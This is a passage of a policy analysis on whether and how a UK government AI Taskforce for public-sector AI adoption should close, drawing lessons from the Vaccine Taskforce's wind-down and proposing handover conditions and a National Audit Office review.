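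Bingham told MPs in December 2022 that the country was not much better prepared for another pandemic. She complained that the government had let many of the taskforce's initiatives lapse, and that Whitehall still had few people who understood vaccines or had good relationships with the industry. She was obviously attached to the unit she had led, and the government was only weeks from completing an agreement with Moderna that included a vaccine factory. But a factory would not supply the expertise and industry relationships she said Whitehall lacked. Many of the taskforce's experts had come from companies for a limited time, and they took their contacts and judgement with them when they left.

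Preparing for the next pandemic was one of Johnson's three original objectives, and it suffered most because it had no natural finishing point. Ministers could see when enough people had been offered a vaccine, but not when the country was ready enough for a disease that did not yet exist. Preparations were also easy to cut once the emergency had passed.

### What closing would mean for AI

Most of the AI Taskforce's work is of this second kind, because the public sector will never finish adopting AI. Suppliers keep changing their models, staff keep changing jobs, and a tool that was safe last year may need testing again.

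The taskforce could still end its work on individual projects. For example, Ilott's team might agree to hand over the letter-summarising tool in job centres once the Department for Work and Pensions has its own budget and technical staff for the tool, and has managed one change of model without help. The last condition matters because a tool is easy to keep running until the supplier replaces the model it uses. If the department failed, the taskforce would know that it had left too early.

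Closing the whole unit would require more preparation. The Government Digital Service could take over shared contracts and technical advice, and departments could run their own tools, but one organisation would still need to compare results across government and stop what isn't working. All of these bodies would need money and experienced staff before the taskforce closed. Secondees from industry should spend their last few months working beside the officials who will replace them, which would address part of Bingham's complaint.

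The government could instead make the taskforce permanent, as Sunak's government did with the safety half of its 2023 unit. AISI survived a change of governing party and the abolition of its department, although its website still listed it under DSIT on 30 November 2026. A permanent adoption unit could keep its experts and its records of what had failed. It could also become another office that requests spreadsheets from departments long after they stop needing its help.

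A scheduled review would guard against that. Parliament could ask the National Audit Office to examine the taskforce after two years and find out which departments still depended on it. Departments that no longer did could stop reporting to it, and the taskforce could shrink as they left. Burnham may not be Prime Minister by then, and a successor with different priorities could quickly close a unit in the Prime Minister's office. The taskforce should therefore start handing over its first successful tools while it still has his support.
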